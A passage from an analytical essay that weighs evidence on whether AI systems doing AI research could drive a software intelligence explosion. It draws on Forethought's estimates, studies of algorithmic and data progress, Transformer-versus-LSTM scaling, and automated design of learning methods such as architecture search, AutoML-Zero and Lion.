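- It doubles to 2.8, because efficient training also produces more capable AI researchers.
- Improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting, raise it to 4.
- Without growth in the computation available for experiments, it falls to 3.
- Researchers also lose the chance to find methods suited to ever larger machines, which lowers it to 1.7.
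- By about 2030 the easiest improvements will be gone, which leaves 1.2.

Most of these steps are educated guesses, and several are large enough to move the final estimate across the threshold. But the two hardware steps cut r from 4 to 1.7. So even researchers who take a software explosion seriously attribute more than half of the apparent return on research effort to growing computation, which is close to Sutton's view of AI history.

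### Whether computation would really hold AI researchers back

One of Forethought's replies to the manufacturing analogy is that research needs experiments, and better software reduces the compute each experiment takes. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

A sceptic can argue that only experiments close to the size of the leading models are informative, and that developers will use better software to make those models more ambitious too. One of Forethought's responses is that researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. That is encouraging, but predicting how a known method will scale is easier than telling whether a new one will keep its advantage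 at larger scale.

Forethought's other response is historical. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Forethought argues that it did not.

However, the growth of training runs may itself have kept progress going. Some new methods show their advantage only at larger scale, so each increase in scale could have made new easy discoveries possible. Forethought later accepted that this could halve r and "very plausibly" prevent a software intelligence explosion. Halving the estimate of 1.2 would give 0.6, although the 1.2 estimate already includes a similar correction.

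Forethought also objects to applying economists' estimates to such an extreme case. In the studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, whereas a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust both a precise ceiling and a forecast that there is no ceiling.

The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, but AI researchers could become cleverer and faster too. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be in a laboratory where everyone was as good as its best employee. Their median guess was six times as fast. That is slightly more than the factory-based estimate would allow even with unlimited effort, though it is only the opinion of eight people.

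The production function also treats all research as a single activity. AI researchers could concentrate on work that needs little computation, such as improving prompts or the tools that a model uses. In Forethought's view, a shortage of computation would stop progress only if it limited every available route, but researchers may first exhaust the routes that need little computation.

Finally, Forethought finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would be unable to make progress even ten times as fast as today. It admits that a sceptic could accept that limit. The disagreement is largely about intuition, because nobody has observed a laboratory with such researchers.

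Forethought thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. The table shows that the exact value matters little when effort has grown a hundredfold but a great deal when it has grown a millionfold. Limited computation might therefore have little effect on the early stages of an explosion but stop the later ones. In its April 2025 note, Forethought put the chance of a large explosion at 10 to 40%. It defined a large explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training computation (computation multiplied by efficiency) within a year, without new hardware.

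Its August paper simulates what happens after a laboratory replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It estimates a chance of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one, and about 20% that more than ten would. The probabilities seem to show more confidence than in April, but the threshold is much lower, because three years of progress is roughly a 1,000-fold increase in effective computation. The simulation also sets the elasticity at exactly 1, which excludes the ceiling that sceptics expect. It starts after AI systems have taken over all of the research, so both probabilities are conditional on that happening.

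### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the dispute about the production function. They study how strongly an improvement in AI leads to further improvement, without specifying how effort and computation combine. Whitfill and Wu are among the nine authors, and the paper calls their earlier estimates inconclusive.

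The model describes a loop. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. The authors call the acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human staff or chips. This happens when three quantities multiply to more than 1:

1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and it plays the same role as r. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the authors set it at 1.
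2. The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, each time efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7).
3. The response of research effort to capability is the unknown.

Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

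The paper makes a rough estimate of the actual figure by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. The estimate assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period, and uses a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic staff later reported in a survey. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9% per point. The three quantities then multiply to about 0.56, a little over half of what the loop needs to reach the threshold. Reaching it would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

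The paper describes the fourfold figure as very likely too high. Labour is also only part of research effort, so the true response may be well below 9%. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the paper suggests that the latest improvements in AI have probably helped research more than earlier ones did. The loop could be getting stronger while the average stays below the threshold.

The result also depends heavily on the return to research. The paper lists several estimates of algorithmic progress, including one of tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. In a 2026 research note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and Whitfill call their own calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. The calculation is more useful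 for identifying which quantities laboratories should measure than for estimating how close they are to an explosion.

An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose that training a model involves two steps, each using half the computation, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced that step's computation to zero, overall efficiency would only double. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. It starts from the common observation that agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit.

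Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making an existing model run faster. They expect it to help less with new architectures, which take many resources to test, and consider it plausible that agents will be worse at finding breakthroughs that let models learn efficiently in new environments. Sutton is looking for general methods of this last kind. Automated research might therefore speed up improvements to current systems for some time before it produces a better way to learn.

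### What the models imply for the bitter lesson

If research effort and computation are complements, Sutton's advice to plan research around the growth of computation applies to AI researchers as much as to human ones. A laboratory with a million AI researchers and no spare chips for experiments would gain little by adding another million.

If research effort and computation are substitutes, a laboratory with fewer chips could keep up by doing better research. That would weaken the case for putting computation first, but less than it seems to, because AI researchers also run on chips. The laboratory would still be turning computation into progress, but it would use more of it to run AI researchers and less to run experiments.

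Neither result settles whether the best systems will be general or tailored, because these models treat research effort as a single number, L. An agent that writes ten thousand rules for one game and an agent that invents a better learning method both add to L. Forethought says that its simulation models only how quickly AI systems would improve software, not how they would do it.

The models bear on the question only indirectly, through the timing argument in the previous section. Making a general method more efficient has much the same effect as giving it more computation. If a general method's efficiency doubled every month, it would catch up with a tailored design that had a threefold advantage in about seven weeks. If it doubled every five days, catching up would take about eight days. An explosion in general methods could therefore make even a design that took two days to build obsolete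 soon after it was finished, without any new chips. Tailored designs would last longer if progress fizzled out.

Eth and Davidson raise one possibility that would overturn the lesson. They suggest that if hardware were fixed and AI researchers were plentiful, the field might move from machine learning to designing AI systems explicitly, in a way "reminiscent of GOFAI", the good old-fashioned AI that Patel asked Sutton about. They reason that explicit design needs a lot of thought but few experiments. Forethought's August paper similarly mentions that AI could, in the limit, write knowledge directly into a system instead of having the system learn it.

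Both are speculations that cannot be tested with the models, because the estimates of r come mostly from a period when people were improving systems that learn. The returns to explicit design could be much higher or much lower when AI systems do the designing.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which laboratories give research teams random amounts of labour and computation, which would show how well one input replaces the other. Using AI labour would make the experiment cheaper. To test the bitter lesson as well, the laboratories would have to record whether teams with plenty of labour and little computation built more knowledge of the task into their systems, and whether those systems kept their advantage when computation grew.

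## What past progress owed to computation and what to ideas

AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would have to make progress mainly through better ideas. It is hard to tell from the history of AI how far ideas alone can go, because computation was growing the whole time. Several studies have tried to separate the two contributions. Computer vision and chess, two of the fields Sutton wrote about, also provide evidence that his essay did not use.

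### Twenty years of computer vision papers

Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, checked whether computer vision researchers had moved towards the methods Sutton recommends. They sampled 200 papers a year from 2005 to 2024 from CVPR, a leading conference in the field. Three language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) scored each paper's title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five criteria: learning from data over engineering by hand, search over rules of thumb, the ability to improve with more computation, generality, and reliance on mathematical principles over imitation of the brain.

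The scores for learning and for scaling with computation rose over the two decades, most steeply between 2015 and 2020, as deep learning spread through the field. The search score did not rise similarly. Yousefi and Collins concluded that vision research had made limited use of search, and they thought models that use more computation for each answer, such as OpenAI's o1, might change that.

The search score may not mean much, though. The models' instructions listed gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, as a form of search, so almost any deep learning paper should have scored well. In a sample rating, one model gave 8 out of 10 for search to the abstract that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its stated reason was that the design's central mechanism "can be considered a form of search over heuristics", which is not what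 Sutton means by search.

The three models agreed fairly well on four of the scores but hardly at all on the one about mathematical principles. No human expert checked the scores.

The study also compared the scores with citations. In 2015, each extra point on the combined 50-point scale was associated with about 15% more citations, and the scale accounted for 17% of the variation in citations. In most years it accounted for less than 5%, and in 2021 for almost none. Citations are also a poor guide to whether a method works, since researchers cite what their colleagues are doing, which by the late 2010s was deep learning. The study therefore shows that a field adopted the methods Sutton favours, but not how much those methods would have achieved on slower chips.

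### Stockfish and Leela

Chess engines provide more direct evidence because they can play each other. Leela Chess Zero, like AlphaZero, started with only the rules and learned by playing an enormous number of games against itself. Stockfish, which AlphaZero beat in 2017, still relied on fast search and a scoring function that experts wrote by hand. In August 2020 its developers added a small neural network that could do the scoring instead.

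The blog essay *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* presents the result as a counterexample to Sutton. According to the essay, the Stockfish team adopted Leela's deep learning techniques, trained a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's best, and "crushed Leela overnight".

According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the type of neural network called NNUE came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The developers trained Stockfish's network on evaluations of millions of positions, produced by searches of moderate depth. The network runs efficiently on ordinary processors, but the Chessprogramming wiki says that it roughly halved Stockfish's search speed. Stockfish still became at least 80 Elo points stronger, enough to score about 61% against the version without the network.

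Chess.com's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reported a gain of more than 100 Elo points in less than a month, which it equated to about two years of ordinary improvement. Version 12 was about 130 points stronger than version 11. *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reported that Stockfish with the network and Leela "performed quite comparably" in Chess.com's tests, so the small network at first brought Stockfish level with Leela. Version 13 added at least 35 points, which the Stockfish team attributed to a network retrained on billions of positions, faster code and better search heuristics.

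Sutton's account partly fits this story, since a learned scoring function overtook within weeks the handwritten one that experts had tuned for years. The blog's claim that the team rejected scaling is too strong, because the training data grew from millions of positions to billions. The developers kept the network small and used the computation to produce training examples.

The other half is harder to reconcile with Sutton's argument. The search was still specialised engineering, and the network was small because a chess engine has to examine a great many positions. Together they matched a far larger network that had learned everything from the rules. People took many years to refine that search, and AI systems might do such work much faster. But chess is a single task with fixed rules and a clear score, which makes it easier for a tailored design to keep its value.

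### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

In an older survey covering several decades, Katja Grace found that gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving (cited in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, 2020). Grace suggested treating these figures as optimistic, partly because problems with good measures of success are likely to progress faster.

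*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports an experiment that separates the effects of computation and ideas more cleanly. It used SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. Modern solvers on twenty-year-old computers solved about as many problems as twenty-year-old solvers on modern computers, so ideas had contributed about as much as hardware over that period.

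Most researchers can't afford to rerun old training methods at the size of today's leading language models, so they estimate algorithmic progress from models that already exist. Algorithmic progress here means the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, whether through better methods or better data. If one model needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain score and another needs 10^23 two years later, the requirement has fallen tenfold, or about 3.2-fold a year.

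*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites such yearly gains as evidence that algorithms can progress despite the difficulties Sutton described. Sutton would probably not deny that they progress, but the important question for AI researchers is whether the gains would have happened without growing computation.

Epoch AI reviewed the estimates for language models in an essay for its newsletter. It covered the 2024 paper and 2025 studies by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, by Ho and colleagues, and by Scher.

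| Study | Central estimate | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold a year | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold a year | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6-fold a year | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20-fold a year | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are wide mainly because the data are poor. Companies often do not publish how much computation they used, and models outgrow benchmarks too quickly for any one benchmark to track progress over many years. One common method is to pick a level of performance and draw a line through the few models that reached it. With so few points, the slope can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computation. If efficiency improved at that rate every month, it would grow 5^12-fold in a year, or about 244 million-fold.

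The other method fits a statistical model to many systems at once, which requires assumptions about how progress works. The essay's author helped produce the threefold estimate by assuming that every laboratory has equally good software at any one time. He now calls that assumption clearly false, and he accepts Whitfill's argument that it may have made growth look as much as nine times too fast. None of the estimates fully captures improvements made after the main training run, such as training models to reason. His best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

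Estimates that agree may also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates, each of which implies that some requirement halves every six to eight months. Two of them are about the efficiency of training a model, and the third is about running one.

Even a tenfold efficiency gain each year, which is near the middle of the range, is puzzling. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

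### Transformers against older networks

The threefold estimate implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They removed the improvements from a modern Transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed.

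The team tested changes to how the network transforms its internal values, keeps them in a stable range, and marks word order, and to the schedule for reducing the size of training steps. They also compared Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, with plain gradient descent. No single change cut the computation needed by as much as a factor of four. Adam and the method of keeping values stable were among the few that mattered much.

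They then compared Transformers with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. At about 10^15 FLOP, the modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM. A Transformer without four of the improvements made since 2017 was 4.7 times as efficient, so those four added only about a third at this scale. The team estimated from other papers that inventions it had not tested would contribute less than another factor of ten. Together, these gains come to less than a hundredfold, far short of the 22,000-fold gain.

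The missing gains appeared when the networks grew. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the Transformer's advantage was already 26-fold. The team described the performance of each type of network with a curve:

L = 1.9 + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts the next piece of text, and C is the training computation. The 1.9 is error that no network can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A is a constant for each type of network, and α determines how quickly the remaining error falls as computation grows. The fitted value of α is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

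To match the Transformer's loss, the LSTM's computation must grow as the Transformer's computation, C, to the power 0.093/0.067 ≈ 1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in C. If the curves hold up to 10^23 FLOP, close to the largest training runs of 2024 and 2025 on the trend the team used, the advantage reaches roughly 8,000-fold. Other inventions, such as networks that use only some of their parts for each word, bring the total above 20,000-fold.

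Gundlach and colleagues call such improvements scale-dependent because they reduce the computation needed by a larger factor in larger training runs. Most of the smaller changes appeared to reduce it by about the same factor at every size tested. The researchers found one other important scale-dependent change, in how laboratories divide computation between larger networks and more text.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra computation into larger networks. Under their rule, ten times the computation meant a network about 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that network size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase, and trained a model called Chinchilla using this rule. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the two rules do equally well at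 around 10^19 FLOP, but at 10^23 FLOP the Chinchilla rule reduces the computation needed by about a factor of seven.

For 2025, the paper calculates a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM. Switching to the Transformer, a network that benefits more from computation, accounts for 846-fold under Kaplan's rule. The Chinchilla rule, a better plan for allocating that computation, adds nearly another factor of ten. Because these gains multiply, the paper compares their logarithms, and by that measure the two changes make up 91% of the total.

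### How far to trust the extrapolation

The team's LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the largest figures depend on extending the curves by more than five orders of magnitude, where a small error in the slopes becomes a large one. The paper has given two totals for 2023, 6,930-fold and, in a later calculation, 3,360-fold. Gundlach and colleagues tested the lower total by varying the difference between the two values of α by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured performance at 10^16 FLOP unchanged. The total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, but the same two changes still accounted for most of it.

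The LSTM might also have done better with more tuning. Turning off one setting that earlier researchers had recommended cut the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers but have made no comparable effort for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could narrow the gap or even change how it grows with scale. They also had a small computing budget, with the final experiments taking three days on eight chips.

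The Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold within the range tested. Unless poor settings held back the larger LSTMs in particular, this advantage depends on scale, although most estimates of algorithmic progress assume a single number for every scale.

The paper also shows how bigger training runs can look like new ideas. Suppose a laboratory trains the same improved type of Transformer on more computation each year. Its efficiency stays at a constant factor of two compared with an ordinary Transformer, but appears to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM. If it used the LSTM comparison, the laboratory could report rapid algorithmic progress for years without inventing anything new.

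This strengthens the previous section's objection that economic estimates credit research effort with gains that came from growing computation. According to Epoch AI's essay, some of the same estimates also assumed too slow a rate of progress, which would make research effort look less productive than it was. After weighing both errors, the essay's author thought a software intelligence explosion less likely than he had before. He put the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year at about 15%, near the lower end of Forethought's earlier range of 10 to 40%.

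### Would researchers with fixed chips look for different ideas?

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show what scale-dependence would mean for automated research:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used for training. If A is 10 and T is 100, capability is 1,000, and doubling A doubles it. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. In that case, better algorithms add nothing until the laboratory has more computation, and doubling T would quadruple capability.

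However, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the causation may run the other way, with researchers finding scale-dependent algorithms because they were scaling up computation. Training compute budgets for leading models grew about 4.2-fold a year, so a method that did well in large runs was worth more than one that saved a little computation at every scale. This gave researchers good reason to follow Sutton's advice. AI systems doing research with a fixed stock of chips would have different incentives and might find savings that people had little reason to look for.

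In its essay, Epoch AI doubts that many such savings exist, because people would probably have found them already. That argument is weaker if people were mostly looking for something else. Still, even a small saving on a large training run is worth a lot of money, so laboratories can't have ignored such savings entirely. It is unclear from the record how many are left.

### The case for better data

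Beren Millidge offers a different explanation for the missing gains. He argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of the progress not explained by growth in computation comes from better data, so calling it "algorithmic progress" is misleading. According to the summary of his evidence in Epoch AI's essay, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they pay a great deal for it. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

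Some of these gains themselves depend on computation. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the computation. The 3% doesn't include the computation used to train BERT, so the apparent gain of more than thirtyfold is overstated.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Patel's website, describes a controlled experiment on pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns by predicting large amounts of text. The experimenters chose a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models using combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10^19 FLOP per model, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

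At the largest size, six years of better text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, better text accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. The two gains overlapped. If they had been independent, the combined reduction would have been a factor of 12 × 3.7 ≈ 44, but it was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

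This result may conflict with Gundlach and colleagues' less than it seems to, because the two experiments tested largely different things. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2, already a Transformer, so the comparison begins after the switch from LSTMs. The experimenters also found the best balance between network size and amount of text for every combination, so even the oldest recipe benefits from the Chinchilla rule. Their design therefore leaves out the two changes that mattered most in the other study. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so they could not have detected gains from data.

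Better data may also matter less in larger models. The experimenters point out that a small network has little capacity and has to use it on good text, while a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering can hurt a large model if it leaves so little text that training has to repeat it many times. The benchmarks also affect the result. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than the older and narrower collection used for 2019, probably because the tests mostly involved ordinary English prose.

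The data explanation fits some facts better than scale-dependence does. Epoch AI's essay notes that models recently improved during a year when training computation grew little. It concludes that both explanations probably matter, and that neither clearly accounts for all the measured progress.

### What better data would mean for AI researchers

If better data accounts for much of past progress, automated researchers have more to gain from a fixed stock of chips. The twelvefold saving came with training computation held constant, which is the condition they would face. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports Ryan Greenblatt's view that automated researchers could make many of the historical improvements by trial and error. They could train small models on different selections of text and keep the selection that worked best. Data might then improve considerably faster.

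That kind of work could run out, though. Most of the text collections in the experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages, and selections from a fixed archive can improve only so much. The experiment did not test synthetic data, which might extend the supply. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow an acceleration driven by AI researchers but not stop it.

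Better data can count for or against Sutton's argument, depending on how developers obtain it. By 2025, developers were filtering data with classifiers trained to predict which texts would improve a model. This replaces human judgement with learning, as Sutton recommends. Buying examples from experts is much closer to building in human knowledge. Rogers asks why scaling also needs more data if more computation is the solution, and Sutton does not directly answer this in his essay.

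### Ideas for using computation

The largest gains in language models that anyone has traced to particular ideas came from better ways of using computation. Other ideas were of little use until models had grown. Epoch AI's essay suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 on human feedback, or training it to reason, would probably have been a waste of time. Changes that save no arithmetic can also matter, because they can make larger models possible to train. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* credits much of the research on model design with keeping training runs from breaking down as they grew.

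But somebody had to find these ideas, and growing budgets would have replaced them only slowly. If the 846-fold estimate for the Transformer is right, a laboratory that kept using LSTMs would have needed 846 times the computation to get the same result. With budgets growing 4.2-fold a year, that result would have come ln 846 / ln 4.2 ≈ 4.7 years later.

Laboratories with plenty of computation still used it badly. Kaplan's rule stood for about two years before Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it. Later studies traced the error partly to the small models Kaplan's team had tested, and AI researchers who can run only small experiments could make the same mistake.

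## Automated design of learning methods without language models

Automating the design of learning methods also relies on small experiments, because a computer can try thousands of designs only if each test takes little compute. Researchers began this kind of automation well before language models could write useful code. Their programs used search and learning to design parts of AI systems that people had designed by hand. These programs were the first direct test of the bitter lesson on AI research itself. Most of the experiments date from 2016 to 2023, but the most ambitious one appeared in 2025.

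### Searching for a neural network

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, built a program that designs neural networks. Such a program needs a search space (the set of designs it may consider), a search strategy for choosing which design to try next, and an evaluator that scores each design. Their main experiment on images used the following:

- Search space: a stack of convolutional layers. For each layer, the program chose a filter height and width of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, a filter count of 24, 36, 48 or 64, and which earlier layers to take input from. Even without the connections, each layer has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 versions, so there are 64^15, or about 10^27, possible 15-layer networks.
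- Search strategy: a second neural network, the controller, wrote out a design one choice at a time and learned from the scores.
- Evaluator: the program trained each network on 45,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories, and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others.

After a test, the controller's weights changed in proportion to (R − b)·∇log P, where P is the probability the controller gave the design, R is the design's score, and b is a running average of recent scores. Choices that led to above-average networks therefore became more likely. Zoph and Le used the cube of the accuracy as the score, which widens the gaps between good networks. For example, the difference between 94% and 95% accuracy becomes 2.7 points instead of one.

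The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics chips (GPUs). It took three to four weeks, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018). That is roughly 17,000 to 22,000 GPU-days.

The controller's best design misclassified 4.47% of the test images. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer, which lowered the error to 3.65%. DenseNet, a comparable human design, had reached 3.74%, but a refined version of DenseNet reached 3.46% with about two thirds as many weights.

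Giving the controller more choices did not improve the search at this budget. When it could also choose how far each filter moves between positions, the best error rose from 5.50% to 6.01%. Zoph and Le then narrowed the choices by having the controller design 13 three-layer blocks instead of 39 separate layers, and the best error fell to 4.47%.

The program did better on text. It designed a recurrent cell, the repeating unit of a network that reads one word at a time, and tested it on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The resulting network had a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier network. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. The cell also slightly improved a translation system without further tuning.

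### The random-search check

Zoph and Le had found that their controller beat random search, which picks designs at random. Later papers proposed faster methods but often compared them with only a few random designs. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, point to one paper that tried a single random design and another that tried 8 for text and 24 for images.

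The experimenters gave random search the same search space as DARTS, a leading method, and about as much computation. Each design in that space is a small cell, and the full network is a stack of copies of that cell. One version of random search stopped training unpromising designs early. The other used weight sharing, which trains one large network containing all the possible cells and then scores each cell using that network's trained weights.

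Random search with weight sharing was about as good as DARTS on text and slightly worse on images. On the Penn Treebank, it reached a perplexity of 55.5, against 55.9 when Li and Talwalkar reran DARTS. A second run of random search, with different random seeds, did worse, at 56.5. On CIFAR-10, the first run of random search had an average error of 2.85%, against 2.78% for DARTS, and five more runs gave between 2.86% and 3.00%.

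If designs chosen at random do nearly as well as those found by a sophisticated search, most designs in the space must already be good, and much of the credit belongs to the people who defined the space. The best of the 24 random designs in the earlier paper had an error of 3.29%, lower than Zoph and Le achieved after training 12,800 networks. Part of that difference comes from better training techniques, which people also invented.

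Human designs also kept improving. Zoph and Le's cell had beaten the LSTM in 2016, but by 2019 an LSTM with automatically tuned settings and a new technique to reduce overfitting had a perplexity of 56.3. Another LSTM, with a new human-designed output layer, reached 54.4 and beat every cell found by automated search in Li and Talwalkar's comparison.

Li and Talwalkar did not rerun Zoph and Le's own search, so the controller may well have done better than chance in that space. Random search also tests hundreds of designs, so computation still contributed to the results. But these programs had not replaced human designers, who had put their knowledge into the search space instead of directly into the network.

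### Starting from school mathematics

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to take human design knowledge out of the search. They argue that random search did well in earlier work because researchers had built search spaces dense with good designs. They limited their own program to 65 operations of roughly high-school level on numbers, vectors and matrices, and excluded derivatives and every concept from machine learning.

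Each candidate is a program with three parts. Setup prepares the memory, Predict outputs a label for an example, and Learn updates the memory using the correct label. All three start empty. The search repeatedly picks a few programs at random, copies the one with the best score, and makes a random change to the copy, such as inserting an instruction. The copy then replaces the oldest program in the population, whatever that program's score.

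Random search could not make enough progress in this space because good programs were too rare. Even for a trivial task, as few as one in 10^12 was good. But evolutionary search rediscovered a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent, a method people had developed by the 1980s. On two-category versions of CIFAR-10, it then found programs that beat a simple network of that kind. These programs used known techniques, such as averaging the weights over the course of training.

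Some searches also started from an existing algorithm and varied the task. When there were few training examples, evolution added something like dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network to keep it from memorising the data. Evolution made the learning steps shrink over time when training had to be fast.

An AutoML-Zero search typically ran for five days on 100 to 1,000 processor cores, each processing 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, so a single search could cover between about 90 billion and 4 trillion programs. This scale was possible only because the tasks were tiny. For the search, the team compressed each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. AutoML-Zero improved on simple neural networks but did not reach the deep networks already used for images, and Real and colleagues called its successes preliminary.

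### Lion, an optimizer that evolved from a human one

Three of the AutoML-Zero researchers later worked on a narrower problem. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched only for an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. They started from a good human design, AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, and the search could rewrite it with 45 mathematical functions.

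The search strategy mattered much more here than it had for DARTS. A random search through more than two million programs found nothing that performed nearly as well as AdamW. Evolution also clearly beat tuning AdamW's constants, even though the tuning used four times as much computation.

Each test took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips, and the whole search used about 3,000 chip-days. One run generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but had to test only about a tenth of them, because most of the others did the same thing as a program it had already scored.

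The training runs that Chen and colleagues wanted to improve could be more than 10,000 times as large as these tests. At some point in a search, the programs would keep getting better on the small tests while getting worse on tasks about 500 times larger. In half of 50 runs, this happened early. The team therefore used a series of larger tests to choose among the promising programs, and then simplified the winner. The result was Lion, which changes the weights according to

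u = sign(0.9·m + 0.1·g)

where g is the current gradient for a weight and m is a running average of past gradients. If m is 0.02 and g is −0.5, the sum is 0.018 − 0.05 = −0.032, and Lion keeps only the minus sign. Apart from a standard term that shrinks large weights, every weight moves by the same amount. Adam also tracks the average squared gradient of each weight to set its step size. Lion doesn't need that, so it uses less memory.

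In Chen and colleagues' tests, Lion raised the accuracy of image classifiers by up to two percentage points and cut the computation for one kind of image training by up to a factor of five. It cut the computation for language modelling by up to half, but on some large text datasets it did not differ from AdamW by a statistically significant amount. Its advantage was also smaller when each training step used fewer than 64 examples.

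Later reviews do not settle how good Lion is, and the strongest figures for it still come from the team that discovered it. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) calls its performance "superior or comparable" on several large tasks. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) says that whether an optimizer found on small tasks will also work for full-scale language models depends on how well the small tasks reflect the large ones. It recommends especially careful validation across model sizes.

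### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. An update rule specifies how the agent's network changes after each stretch of experience. People had spent decades devising such rules when Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) tried to learn one from data in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that the rule was learned on simple tasks such as grid worlds and still transferred to Atari video games.

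A DeepMind team published a much larger attempt, DiscoRL, in *Nature*, in 2025. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, the project's web page, describe how they replaced the human-written rule with a neural network called the meta-network. The process works as follows:

1. An agent plays a game. At each step its network gives a probability for each action, along with extra predictions that have no assigned meaning.
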